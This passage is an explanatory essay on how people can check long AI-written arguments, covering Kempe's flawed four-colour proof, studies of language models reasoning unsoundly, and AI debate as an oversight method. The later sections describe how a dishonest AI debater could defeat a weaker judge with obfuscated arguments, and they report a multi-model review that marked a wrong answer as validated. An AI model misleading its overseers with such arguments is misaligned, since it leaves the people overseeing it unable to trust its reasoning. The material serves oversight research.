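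Frege's long argument was less damaged than one would expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the laws of arithmetic follow from a single consequence of his theory, Hume's Principle: the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs can be paired off with the Gs. Unlike Basic Law V, this principle is consistent. Logicians could rescue the argument because they understood it well enough to see how little of Basic Law V it needed, which reviewers could not have learned from testing the law alone.

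Hume's Principle is still not conservative, since it implies, for any number n, that at least n things exist. In 1990 the philosopher George Boolos produced another principle of the same form that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle. Philosophers call this the Bad Company problem, and it cannot arise between conservative definitions. If an AI coined two concepts by postulating their properties, each could pass every test separately, and an argument that used both could still prove anything.

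### Science needs concepts that are not conservative

Belnap's requirement that new concepts be conservative, if applied everywhere, would rule out much of science, including the concepts of electrons and genes, along with tonk. Physicists value the concept of an electron because it leads to new conclusions about lightning and magnets, which people could describe long before they had heard of electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a scientific theory, if treated as a definition of its own terms, breaks both criteria.

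That would be a mistake, but the requirement still helps sort out which claims need evidence. Rudolf Carnap proposed dividing a theory into two parts. For a very simple theory of genes, the first part might be that organisms contain something that parents pass to their offspring and that affects how the offspring develop. The second part, now known as the Carnap sentence, is that if there is anything of that kind, genes are of that kind. The Carnap sentence is conservative because it only attaches a name, although it does not let anyone eliminate the word "gene". The first part doesn't contain the word "gene" and could be false, so biologists have to support it as they would any other claim about organisms.

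The new consequences of a concept therefore need support of their own. Defining a word can't make Mercury larger than Venus or a treatment safe, even if those claims follow from the definition. If an argument uses a new concept to get from one familiar claim to another, a reviewer can ask what supports that step apart from the concept. For "Boche", the question is whether Germans are crueller than other Europeans, and they are not.

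It will often be much harder. The first part of a rich theory can be as long and obscure as the theory itself, because it describes everything the new things are supposed to do. The step in question may also be impossible to observe, which may be why the AI gave an argument at all. The reviewer then has to rely on how well the theory has done elsewhere, despite the limits of that evidence. A good concept can also stop being good. Brandom accepts that, on one version of his view, people who are wrong about the laws of nature are also using incorrect concepts, so that every scientific discovery may change what a concept permits.

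### Definitions too long to undo

In principle, an argument that uses a conservative concept always has a version in the old vocabulary, but that version can be far too long to write down. A reviewer therefore cannot always avoid the concept by asking for that version.

Suppose we define a₁ as 1 + 1, a₂ as a₁ + a₁, a₃ as a₂ + a₂, and so on up to a₃₀. The thirty definitions fit on a page. Each one after the first uses the previous term twice, so the length doubles at every step when we write the terms out in full, and a₃₀ becomes a sum of 1,073,741,824 ones. Writing one of them per second would take 34 years. Arithmetic already has a shorter name for that number, but a concept that organises a proof may have no convenient substitute.

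In 1987, Boolos gave an example of a short inference that can be proved in about a page if the proof may refer to collections, defined in a way that avoids Russell's paradox. Such collections are a conservative addition, so a proof without them also exists, but in a standard system of logic the shortest one has more symbols than the observable universe has atoms. A human reviewer who refuses to learn the concept may therefore have no readable argument left. Proof checkers handle long chains of definitions by unfolding a definition only where a step requires it.

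### Models that define a concept correctly and then misuse it

Even if a concept is sound and explicitly defined, an AI may not follow the definition when it reasons. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models that could define a concept then misused it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly hid the absence of real villages.

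The paper starts from the premise that examinations work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question exposes the error. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers them all correctly must have the right concept, and if no question is superfluous. A machine that can misunderstand in ways no person does might answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong.

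The researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to decide whether something was an example of the concept, to produce an example to specification, and to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

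The models got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

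Requiring more than a definition before crediting a model with a concept brought a modest improvement when the researchers simulated it. They also required several correct classifications, then checked whether the model got ten more right.

Another experiment tested whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept or no consistent idea. Each model generated an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. The reported scores are double the rate at which models disagreed with themselves. The actual rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In a further experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. In one case, Claude correctly concluded that two people whose great-grandfathers were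 brothers are third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it.

These results have two weaknesses. The paper gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but it does not measure how people perform on the same tasks. This matters for the psychology questions, which asked whether internet forum posts showed a particular bias. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably misjudge some of those posts. The self-grading experiment also counts every disagreement as a misunderstanding of the concept, though some may be careless slips.

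The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates should not be read as estimates for current systems. The models trained to reason contradicted themselves much less than the others, but one of them, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, as many as the worst model in the study.

The idea of a keystone does not depend on those rates. Teachers can write good exams about haiku because they have seen generations of pupils get haiku wrong. When an AI has just coined a concept, nobody has yet seen anyone get it wrong, so reviewers have to choose their questions without knowing which misunderstandings to look for.

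## Errors in the steps between concept and conclusion

An argument can also fail when its concept is sound and everyone understands it. The classic case is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians still use the concept he introduced, but the proof was wrong, and nobody published the flaw until 1890.

### Kempe's colour swaps

Kempe set out to prove that four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point do not count as sharing a border.

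Mathematicians now call Kempe's main tool a Kempe chain. A red-green chain, for example, consists of a red or green country and every country you can reach from it by crossing borders without leaving red and green territory. Swapping the two colours throughout the chain never gives neighbouring countries the same colour. Neighbours inside the chain had different colours before the swap and still do. A country that borders the chain from outside must be blue or yellow, because a red or green one would have belonged to the chain. A reviewer who tested single swaps on a thousand maps would therefore never see one fail.

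Kempe correctly showed that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. He removed such a country, X, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put X back. If the neighbours of X used three colours or fewer, X could take an unused colour. If they used all four, he had to free one up for X.

The proof correctly handles the case where X has four neighbours, A, B, C and D in order around it, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If the red-green chain that starts at A does not reach C, swapping its colours turns A green and leaves C green, so X can be red. If the chain does reach C, it forms a closed ring with X, with B on one side and D on the other. The blue-yellow chain that starts at B cannot cross this ring to reach D, so swapping its colours turns B yellow and leaves D yellow, and X can be blue.

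The argument gets harder when X has five neighbours, and Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* explains it case by case. In the last case, the neighbours A to E are red, blue, yellow, green and blue. A red-yellow chain joins A to C and separates B from D. A red-green chain joins A to D and separates E from C. Kempe swapped blue and green in B's chain, which turns B green, and blue and yellow in E's chain, which turns E yellow. The neighbours should then be red, green, yellow, green and yellow, which leaves blue for X.

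Here is a map of nine countries on which this fails:

| Country | Colour | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| X | None yet | A, B, C, D, E |
| A | Red | B, E, F, G, X |
| B | Blue | A, C, F, X |
| C | Yellow | B, D, F, H, X |
| D | Green | C, E, G, H, X |
| E | Blue | A, D, G, X |
| F | Green | A, B, C, G, H |
| G | Yellow | A, D, E, F, H |
| H | Red | C, D, F, G |

The red-yellow chain runs A–G–H–C and the red-green chain runs A–F–H–D, so this is Kempe's last case. B's blue-green chain contains only B and F. Swapping it turns B green, as planned, and turns F blue. But F was part of the red-green chain that kept E's blue-yellow chain from reaching C. With F blue, E's chain runs E–G–F–C, and swapping it turns C blue. The neighbours of X are now red, green, blue, green and yellow, so no colour is free for X. Swapping E's chain first fails in the same way, except that D turns blue instead of C. Making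 both swaps at once turns F and G blue, although they share a border.

In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map that exposed the error in Kempe's attempted proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof relies on two colour swaps, and Heawood wrote that each "prevents the other from being of any avail". Either swap is valid if made alone, but Kempe assumed that the second would still work after the first.

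The nine-country map has a four-colouring, with A and D red, B, E and H green, C and G yellow, and F and X blue. It therefore refutes the proof but not the theorem.

Sipka suggests that the flaw lasted so long because Kempe's paper is almost all prose, and its sixteen diagrams mostly illustrate definitions, with none working through a non-trivial map. Trying a few maps would probably not have exposed the flaw. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, note that the method never fails on a map of eight countries or fewer. Five groups independently programmed the method and ran it on the nine-country map above, taking the countries in each of the 362,880 possible orders. Four of the programs failed in about 14% of the orders, and the fifth, which differed in its details, failed in under 4%. On another nine-country map that can defeat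 the method, every program failed less than 2% of the time.

Heawood himself used Kempe chains to prove that five colours are always enough. If country X has five neighbours in five different colours, we can pick four of them and repeat the four-neighbour argument, which needs only one swap. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken also used the chains in their proof of the four-colour theorem, completed in 1976. Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that Kempe had in effect listed four arrangements, countries with two, three, four or five neighbours, and that every map he needed to consider contains at least one of them. Kempe then tried to show that a colouring of the rest of the map always extends to the arrangement, if necessary after some swaps, and succeeded for all but the country with five neighbours.

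Kempe's colour swaps can fail for a single country with five neighbours, so Appel and Haken replaced that case with larger arrangements for which the swaps work. One of these, the Birkhoff diamond, is a cluster of four countries with five neighbours each. There are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring of countries around it. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe swaps convert the other fifteen into colourings that extend to it. According to East Tennessee State University's *The Four-Colour Theorem*, the full list had 1,482 arrangements, too many to check without a computer.

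### Errors that experts missed

Errors in modern mathematics can also go unnoticed for years, as Kempe's did for eleven. In *Univalent Foundations*, a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Voevodsky (2014) described two errors of his own, one that stood for about seven years and another that stood for twenty-four.

Voevodsky wrote one of the papers in 1992–93. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the material while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma as stated could not be repaired. A weaker lemma was enough for every application, and he published the correction in 2006.

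Voevodsky's other paper, written with Mikhail Kapranov, dates from 1989. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that its main result could not be true, but he could not identify the faulty step, so it was unclear whether the mistake was in the paper or in his counterexample. Voevodsky believed the paper was correct until the autumn of 2013.

Voevodsky did not think these were rare accidents. In his experience, mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it looks like other arguments they know to be correct. AI-written proofs often look familiar in this way, whether or not the AI that wrote them has proved reliable.

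### How the risk adds up

According to the magazine Nautilus, Voevodsky made two errors in about 60 papers. If each paper had a hundred steps, which is a pure guess, he made one known error per 3,000 steps. Even at that low rate, an argument of a thousand steps would have a 28% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors occur independently.

If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that every step is right is the product of the chances for each step. For a hundred steps that are each 99% likely to be right, that is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A reviewer who is 99% sure of each of the hundred steps should therefore think that at least one is probably wrong.

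Independence is a strong assumption, but a cruder rule holds without it. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances of error. The sum counts every case with an error at least once, and cases with several errors more than once, so it is never too low.

| Chance of error per step | Steps | Chance that all are right, if independent | Minimum chance, however the errors are related |
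|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

Under this rule, a reviewer can be 99% sure of a hundred-step argument only if the chances of error in its steps add up to no more than 1%, an average of one in 10,000 per step. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that figure for steps they cannot follow.

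Errors in an argument built on a new concept are unlikely to be independent. Suppose forty steps use the concept, and there is a 5% chance that it permits a bad inference that makes all forty wrong. If nothing else can go wrong with them, each step is 95% reliable. Multiplying as if the steps were independent gives a 13% chance that all forty are right, but the real chance is 95%, because the steps are either all right or all wrong. Adding the forty error probabilities doesn't help either, since it gives an upper bound of 200% on the chance of any error. In this situation it makes sense to spend most of the effort checking the one inference that all forty steps share.

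The shared flaw does more damage when reviewers rely on one piece of evidence to make up for weaknesses in another. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. If half of each argument's risk comes from a concept they share, that chance rises to just over 5%. Similarly, a reviewer who spot-checks ten of the forty steps while relying on the same bad inference will approve all ten.

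A flaw in one proof passes to every proof that depends on it. Quanta Magazine (2015) reports Voevodsky's worry that mistakes accumulate this way as mathematics grows. The 62-page OpenAI paper on polynomial equations is exposed to this risk because it needs two other new results from the same release.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Researchers have measured how often AI systems make errors in their reasoning steps. They gave models problems with known answers, then marked the answer and the reasoning separately.

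Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, had International Mathematical Olympiad medallists write 200 new inequality problems. Each problem asks for a number or for the relation between two expressions, so a program can mark the answer. Four further automated judges checked the reasoning for generalising from a few convenient cases, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and wrong calculations.

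One training problem in the same collection shows how the first of these faults can still lead to a correct answer. It asks for the minimum of √(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²). Someone who tries only equal values of a, b and c will find the lowest value at one half and answer 3√2/2, or about 2.12. That is correct, but a proof must also rule out a lower value for unequal numbers. The same shortcut fails on easier problems. If a and b are non-negative and add up to 2, setting them equal gives a product of 1, but the lowest possible product is 0.

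Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models. Scores fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points when solutions had to pass all five judges instead of being marked on their answers alone. OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, and it did no better when allowed to write eight times as much. Its successor, o3, levelled off at around 31%. The exact figures are uncertain because the judges were themselves language models, and the one for calculations agreed with human markers only 71% of the time. The judges for toy cases and logical gaps agreed with them 91% and 96% of the time.

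Human markers found a similar gap. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models whose developers had trained them with rewards for correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged every step in three rounds, with a different marker each round.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
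|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning collection | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models got 80% of the answers right, but only half of those right answers came with sound reasoning. On the hardest problems none did, so a correct answer was the weakest evidence of sound reasoning there, although 13 answers are a small sample.

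Results were similar when models had to write proofs instead of giving final answers. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 200 proof problems at school and undergraduate level. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 59.5% right. One typical error they list is checking a claim for 1, 3 and 5 and then declaring it true for all positive whole numbers, the same kind of mistake the reviewers of Euler values made.

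Some of these failures might still come from misunderstanding the concepts involved. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) largely avoided that problem by using abstract symbols and a few fixed rules in tasks that required almost no subject knowledge. A program checked the proofs. Some of the 24 models did very well on the basic tasks, but models often wrote proof steps that they correctly rejected when shown the same inference by itself.

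### First Proof

School and competition problems have tidy answers, which makes guessing easier than in research. In early 2026 the First Proof project put ten questions to the best publicly available systems, among them GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The questions came from mathematicians' own work, the answers were unpublished, and the mathematicians who posed them marked the results. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reports that the systems failed on nearly all the questions, usually giving long, confidently worded proofs.

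The mathematician Martin Hairer asked whether a random field used in quantum physics and a smoothly shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events. They do not, because some event is certain for one and impossible for the other. A model reached the opposite answer by stating, as a fundamental result, that the field is equivalent in this sense to a simpler, well-understood one. That statement is false in three dimensions, so the proof fails even though the rest of it follows correctly from the statement.

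In another failure, similar to Kempe's, the question was about smoothing the corners of a certain kind of faceted surface. The model proved that each corner could be smoothed separately but never checked that the separate smoothings fitted together. A reviewer could approve every listed step, because the step that combined the smoothings was missing from the list. The percentages in the table above are of little use unless the list of steps includes such compatibility claims.

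Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight proofs by a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three of the questions. All eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one important claim without justifying it. They could not confirm that any of the references were invented. Checking references, a fairly easy operational test, would not have revealed these errors. Eight proofs by one model cannot show how common the problem is.

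Having other models review the steps did not reliably help either. *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes a roughly 55-hour attempt on all ten questions, in which several copies of Anthropic's Claude wrote proofs and OpenAI's Codex criticised them. The process downgraded many early claims of success to partial or conditional results. But it marked Hairer's question as closed and fully validated under the heading "Equivalence", which is the wrong answer. One step of the solution again derives a relation between the field and the simpler one. Claude and Codex may well have made the same mistake, in which case another review by Codex would have added little.

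These results are already out of date. Successors of the systems that failed First Proof solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following September. Within days of OpenAI's October 2026 release, readers had found faults in about 2.4% of its papers. That figure is a minimum, since few people had read many of the papers closely by then. It still suggests that errors have become much rarer in the best AI-written mathematics, so reviewers must read more of it to find one.

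### When the conclusion is true anyway

A mathematician might reply that these errors matter less than they seem to, since four colours really are enough and Voevodsky's weaker lemma was enough for every application of the false one. *Right Is Not Enough* can also be read as support for this objection, because 59 of the 88 solutions with unsound reasoning, about two thirds, had the right answer.

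The objection is correct that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The chance that the conclusion is true equals the chance that the argument is sound, plus the chance that it is flawed multiplied by the chance that a flawed argument of its kind has a true conclusion. The argument of a hundred steps has a 37% chance of being sound, so if two thirds of flawed arguments of its kind have true conclusions, its conclusion has a 79% chance of being true. But that two thirds comes from competition problems, where an educated guess is often right. Most proposed medical treatments do not work, so for a two-hundred-page derivation of a new treatment the figure might be one in twenty, which would make the total 40%. In both cases much depends on how plausible the conclusion was without the argument, which is hard for reviewers to judge when the concept is unfamiliar.

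Some conclusions are also simply false. Voevodsky and Kapranov's main result of 1989 was, and so was the answer to Hairer's question.

Repairing a faulty step can take a long time even when the conclusion is true. Voevodsky recalls a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in which one paragraph of a proof was wrong. The replacement ran to 30 pages, was not made public until 1993, and took many more years to be accepted. In the meantime, almost all the paper's claims lacked a proof. The four-colour theorem was not proved until 97 years after Kempe published his flawed proof.

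It is also unclear whether adding more swaps can repair Kempe's method. When their program got stuck, Gethner and colleagues let it try up to 100 more swaps at random. They had to set a limit because nobody knew whether there is always some sequence of swaps that would get the program unstuck. Tilley (2017), in *D-resolvability of vertices in planar graphs*, ran more than 200,000 trials of a program that reduces a colouring to four colours by Kempe swaps alone, and still described the underlying general claim as an open question.

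Heawood and the logicians who saved Frege's arithmetic understood the concepts well enough to see which parts of the arguments were sound. Reviewers who have not learned an AI's concept would have to ask the AI to repair a flawed argument, and would then have to check the new one.

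## Arguments whose flaw cannot be located

Reviewers who cannot find the wrong step in an argument could ask a second AI to look for it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed an oversight method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, often a person. One system might defend a long argument while the other attacks it. The critic only has to lead the judge to one wrong step, so the judge does not have to follow the whole argument.

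### The hope behind debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An AI writes a large change to a program, and a critic objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI traces the function through that input. The critic then objects to one step of the trace, where the function calls a library of ready-made code, saying that the library behaves differently. The AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. A person can settle this last dispute by looking up the version, without having read the program.

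Suppose an argument has 1,048,576 steps. The defender splits it into halves and claims that both are sound. The critic chooses the half that contains a mistake, the defender splits that half, and so on. After 20 choices, the judge has only one step to check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates of this general kind would let a judge with limited time settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which half is wrong. A critic who has to guess has one chance in 1,048,576 of reaching the wrong step if there is only one.

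### Debates between people

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates in which people played every role. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges hired online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful people who could not simply solve the problem themselves.

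Dishonest debaters won in several ways, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. When debaters were evasive, the researchers made them state explicit claims and objections. When debaters used a vague phrase early on and chose its meaning later, the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the debater could replace the teammate.

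One tactic survived every change. A dishonest debater could often present an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but questioning the dishonest debater cannot reveal the error because that debater does not know where it is either. The honest debater can reply only that some step must be wrong and that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

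That reply sounds weak, and it gets weaker as the argument gets longer. If exactly one of an argument's 25 steps is wrong and the honest debater has no idea which, they will say each step is 96% likely to be right, while the dishonest debater says 100%. A judge looking at any one step has to decide between 96% and 100%. With a thousand steps, the honest figure is 99.9%. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

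Mathematicians can be in a similar position even when nobody is dishonest. Carlos Simpson disputed Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem but could not name the faulty step in its proof.

Barnes and Christiano report that they could produce such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and those experts might have found some of them. AI systems might also be much better than people at producing these arguments.

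### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, to illustrate the problem. It is the product of two primes, which nobody could find when Barnes and Christiano wrote. In their imaginary debate, the question is whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater answers yes and runs a test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. A simple version relies on Fermat's theorem that if p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2^14 is 16,384, and dividing that by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. The honest debater's argument has two parts: the theorem is true, and it implies that the test is always right when its result is "not prime".

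The dishonest debater answers no, and also gives two parts, that there is no prime factor below a certain number X and that there is none above X. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater does not know which.

Working out which claim is false is as hard as factoring. In a simplified version of the debate, the dishonest debater starts with the numbers below the square root of RSA-2048, which include exactly one of its two prime factors, and splits the range in half each round. The critic chooses which half to pursue. Only one candidate is left after about 1,024 rounds, so a critic who always chose the correct half would have found the factor. A critic who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still having the factor in the range after ten rounds. Otherwise, the dishonest debater is defending a true claim, that the remaining range contains no factor, and the judge finds nothing wrong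 with it.

The dishonest debater can attack the honest argument in exactly the same way, by saying that one of its two parts must be wrong although it is hard to tell which. The judge sees two very similar debates:

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's position | Any given step is right | Any given step is right |
| Critic's position | Some step is wrong, location unknown | Some step is wrong, location unknown |
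| Result when the judge checks a step | Right | Almost always right |

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could point out that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake in the primality proof is therefore evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is evidence of very little.

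No feature turned up in the physics arguments that would distinguish the obfuscated ones from the honest ones. The obfuscated arguments were long, and one error anywhere could ruin them, but the same was true of many honest ones. The obfuscated arguments also didn't match how the debater had reached the conclusion, but an honest debater often has to argue differently from how they reasoned, because the judge doesn't share the intuitions that led them to the conclusion.

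### Knowing more than one can show

The last difficulty is closest to the problem of a concept coined by an AI. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence whose every step a layperson could check.

The expert's argument is short because it uses concepts that the layperson lacks. The expert may trust these concepts because they have worked in hundreds of earlier cases, without having derived them from anything simpler. For example, an experienced physicist may see at once that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another will not. If asked why, the physicist can say little more than that similar problems went that way.

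If the judge does not accept the concept, the expert has to argue without it, which can make the argument far too long to write out. The expert's skill also may not carry over to the long version, because being excellent at judging positions with a concept gives no particular advantage at finding one bad line among a million that do not use it. So even an honest AI with a sound, well-tested concept may be unable to say which step of an opponent's argument is wrong, or to convince the judge that it would notice an error in an argument like its own.

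Debate was supposed to prevent this by having the debaters unpack only the disputed parts of their concepts. Barnes and Christiano now call that overly optimistic. They think debaters with limited computing power can settle a question only if its full argument, in terms the judge understands, is short enough to check with the debaters' own resources or so robust that it fails only if many steps are wrong. For other questions, they write, people would need either a restricted kind of argument in which debaters reliably find flaws or some reason to trust what a model has learned from data. Operational tests give a reason for such trust, but only within the tested range.

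### Moving the burden to the prover

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round the problem in 2025. In ordinary debate, the critic loses if it cannot locate the flaw. In their version, prover-estimator debate, the AI that makes the argument has to locate mistakes in its opponent's probabilities. One round goes like this:

1. The prover breaks the claim under discussion into sub-claims that together settle it.
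2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be wrong in various combinations.
3. The prover chooses one sub-claim to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that sub-claim down in turn, and the estimator gives new probabilities. If these imply that the old probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points. If they imply an error in the other direction, the prover loses points.

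After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and the prover gains or loses depending on how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict. The estimator always gains what the prover loses. The prover also starts with a small reward, which is larger on average when the estimator thinks the prover's original answer is more probable.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below its square root. It divides the range into ten parts and makes a sub-claim for each, that the part contains no prime factor. The estimator knows from a primality test that exactly one sub-claim is false, but not which, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says 90% is too low. Suppose for simplicity that someone can settle that sub-claim at once. The prover gains 10 points if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses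 90 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

The estimator must be able to describe how the sub-claims depend on one another. If it gave each of the ten sub-claims a 90% chance of being true and treated them as independent, it would have to give the whole argument a 35% chance of being sound (0.9^10). Accounting for the fact that exactly one is false lets it give each sub-claim 90% and the whole argument zero.

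Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game receives at least a certain minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer all the sub-claims and its argument meets a condition called stability. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, using not too much more computing power, that keeps the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover therefore maximizes its reward by answering almost every question correctly.

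The guarantee holds only on average, so the verdict in any given debate can still be wrong. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find one some other way. The bound on the estimator's computing power grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim per round, so the number of sub-claims has to stay small.

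The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now coauthors of the revised version of July 2026.

### What stability demands

An argument is stable if small doubts about its sub-claims cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most probability ε of changing, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

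Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Suppose 60 of 90 studies support it. The conclusion that a majority support the drug fails only if at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. Choosing the 15 at random keeps the doubt about each of the 60 as low as possible, at 25%. Whichever 15 are chosen, the conclusion fails, so a 25% doubt about each study becomes a 100% doubt about the conclusion, and ρ is 4.

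By contrast, suppose an argument needs every one of its 1,000 steps. If one step, chosen at random, is wrong, the argument fails, even though each step has only a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 1,000. Most mathematical proofs need every step, and so do most arguments that apply a concept repeatedly.

The value of ρ also determines how many debates are needed before training gets a useful signal, which is roughly ρ^d for d rounds. Five rounds with ten sub-claims in each produce 100,000 final steps. If ρ is 4 in every round, training needs about 4^5, or 1,024, debates, far fewer than the number of steps. If the argument needs every sub-claim, ρ is 10 and training needs about 10^5, or 100,000, debates, which is no better than reading all the steps.

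The protocol is safe without stability, but it isn't useful without it. Suppose a sound argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, and a dishonest estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right, as if exactly one were wrong. The estimator is completely mistaken about the conclusion, but its probability for each step is only one percentage point too low. The honest prover can gain almost nothing by challenging any step, so it cannot win with this argument. The same strategy that beat the false argument about RSA-2048 therefore also beats a sound one.

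Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol cannot tell true arguments of this kind from false ones, so it rejects both. This makes the method less useful when the conclusion is true, but accepting false conclusions would make it unsafe. The proof that an estimator can resist a dishonest prover does not assume stability. Rejecting both is safe only if people treat the question as still open after an argument is rejected. If the protocol rejects an argument that a plan is dangerous and people conclude that the plan is fine, they could come to harm.

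### How much the result changes

Some researchers who work on debate admire the proof but do not think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments very much. A judge could already avoid being fooled by refusing every argument that might be obfuscated, but that also meant refusing honest arguments that look the same. Barnes and Christiano had described the problem from the start as telling a class of dishonest arguments from a class of honest ones. On this view, prover-estimator debate makes the refusal of doubtful arguments more systematic but does not enable the judge to accept the honest ones among them, including those in the original physics examples.

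The reply is that most people who knew about the problem feared something worse, that a dishonest AI could force an equally capable opponent to solve an impossible problem or lose. The protocol shows that an opponent with similar resources can win without finding the flaw. The remaining problem is to find out how many important questions have stable arguments. Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as in much of medicine, may well have them.

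The critics seem to be right about long chains of reasoning built on a new concept. Such a chain usually depends on every step, and a judge who lacks the concept cannot easily replace it with independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the rest.

Later work suggests that cleverer rules will not remove the limit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses, or picks a sub-claim at random using carefully chosen odds. The critic doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. If the defender's answer is wrong, one run of the debate exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and this holds for each question,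 not only on average.

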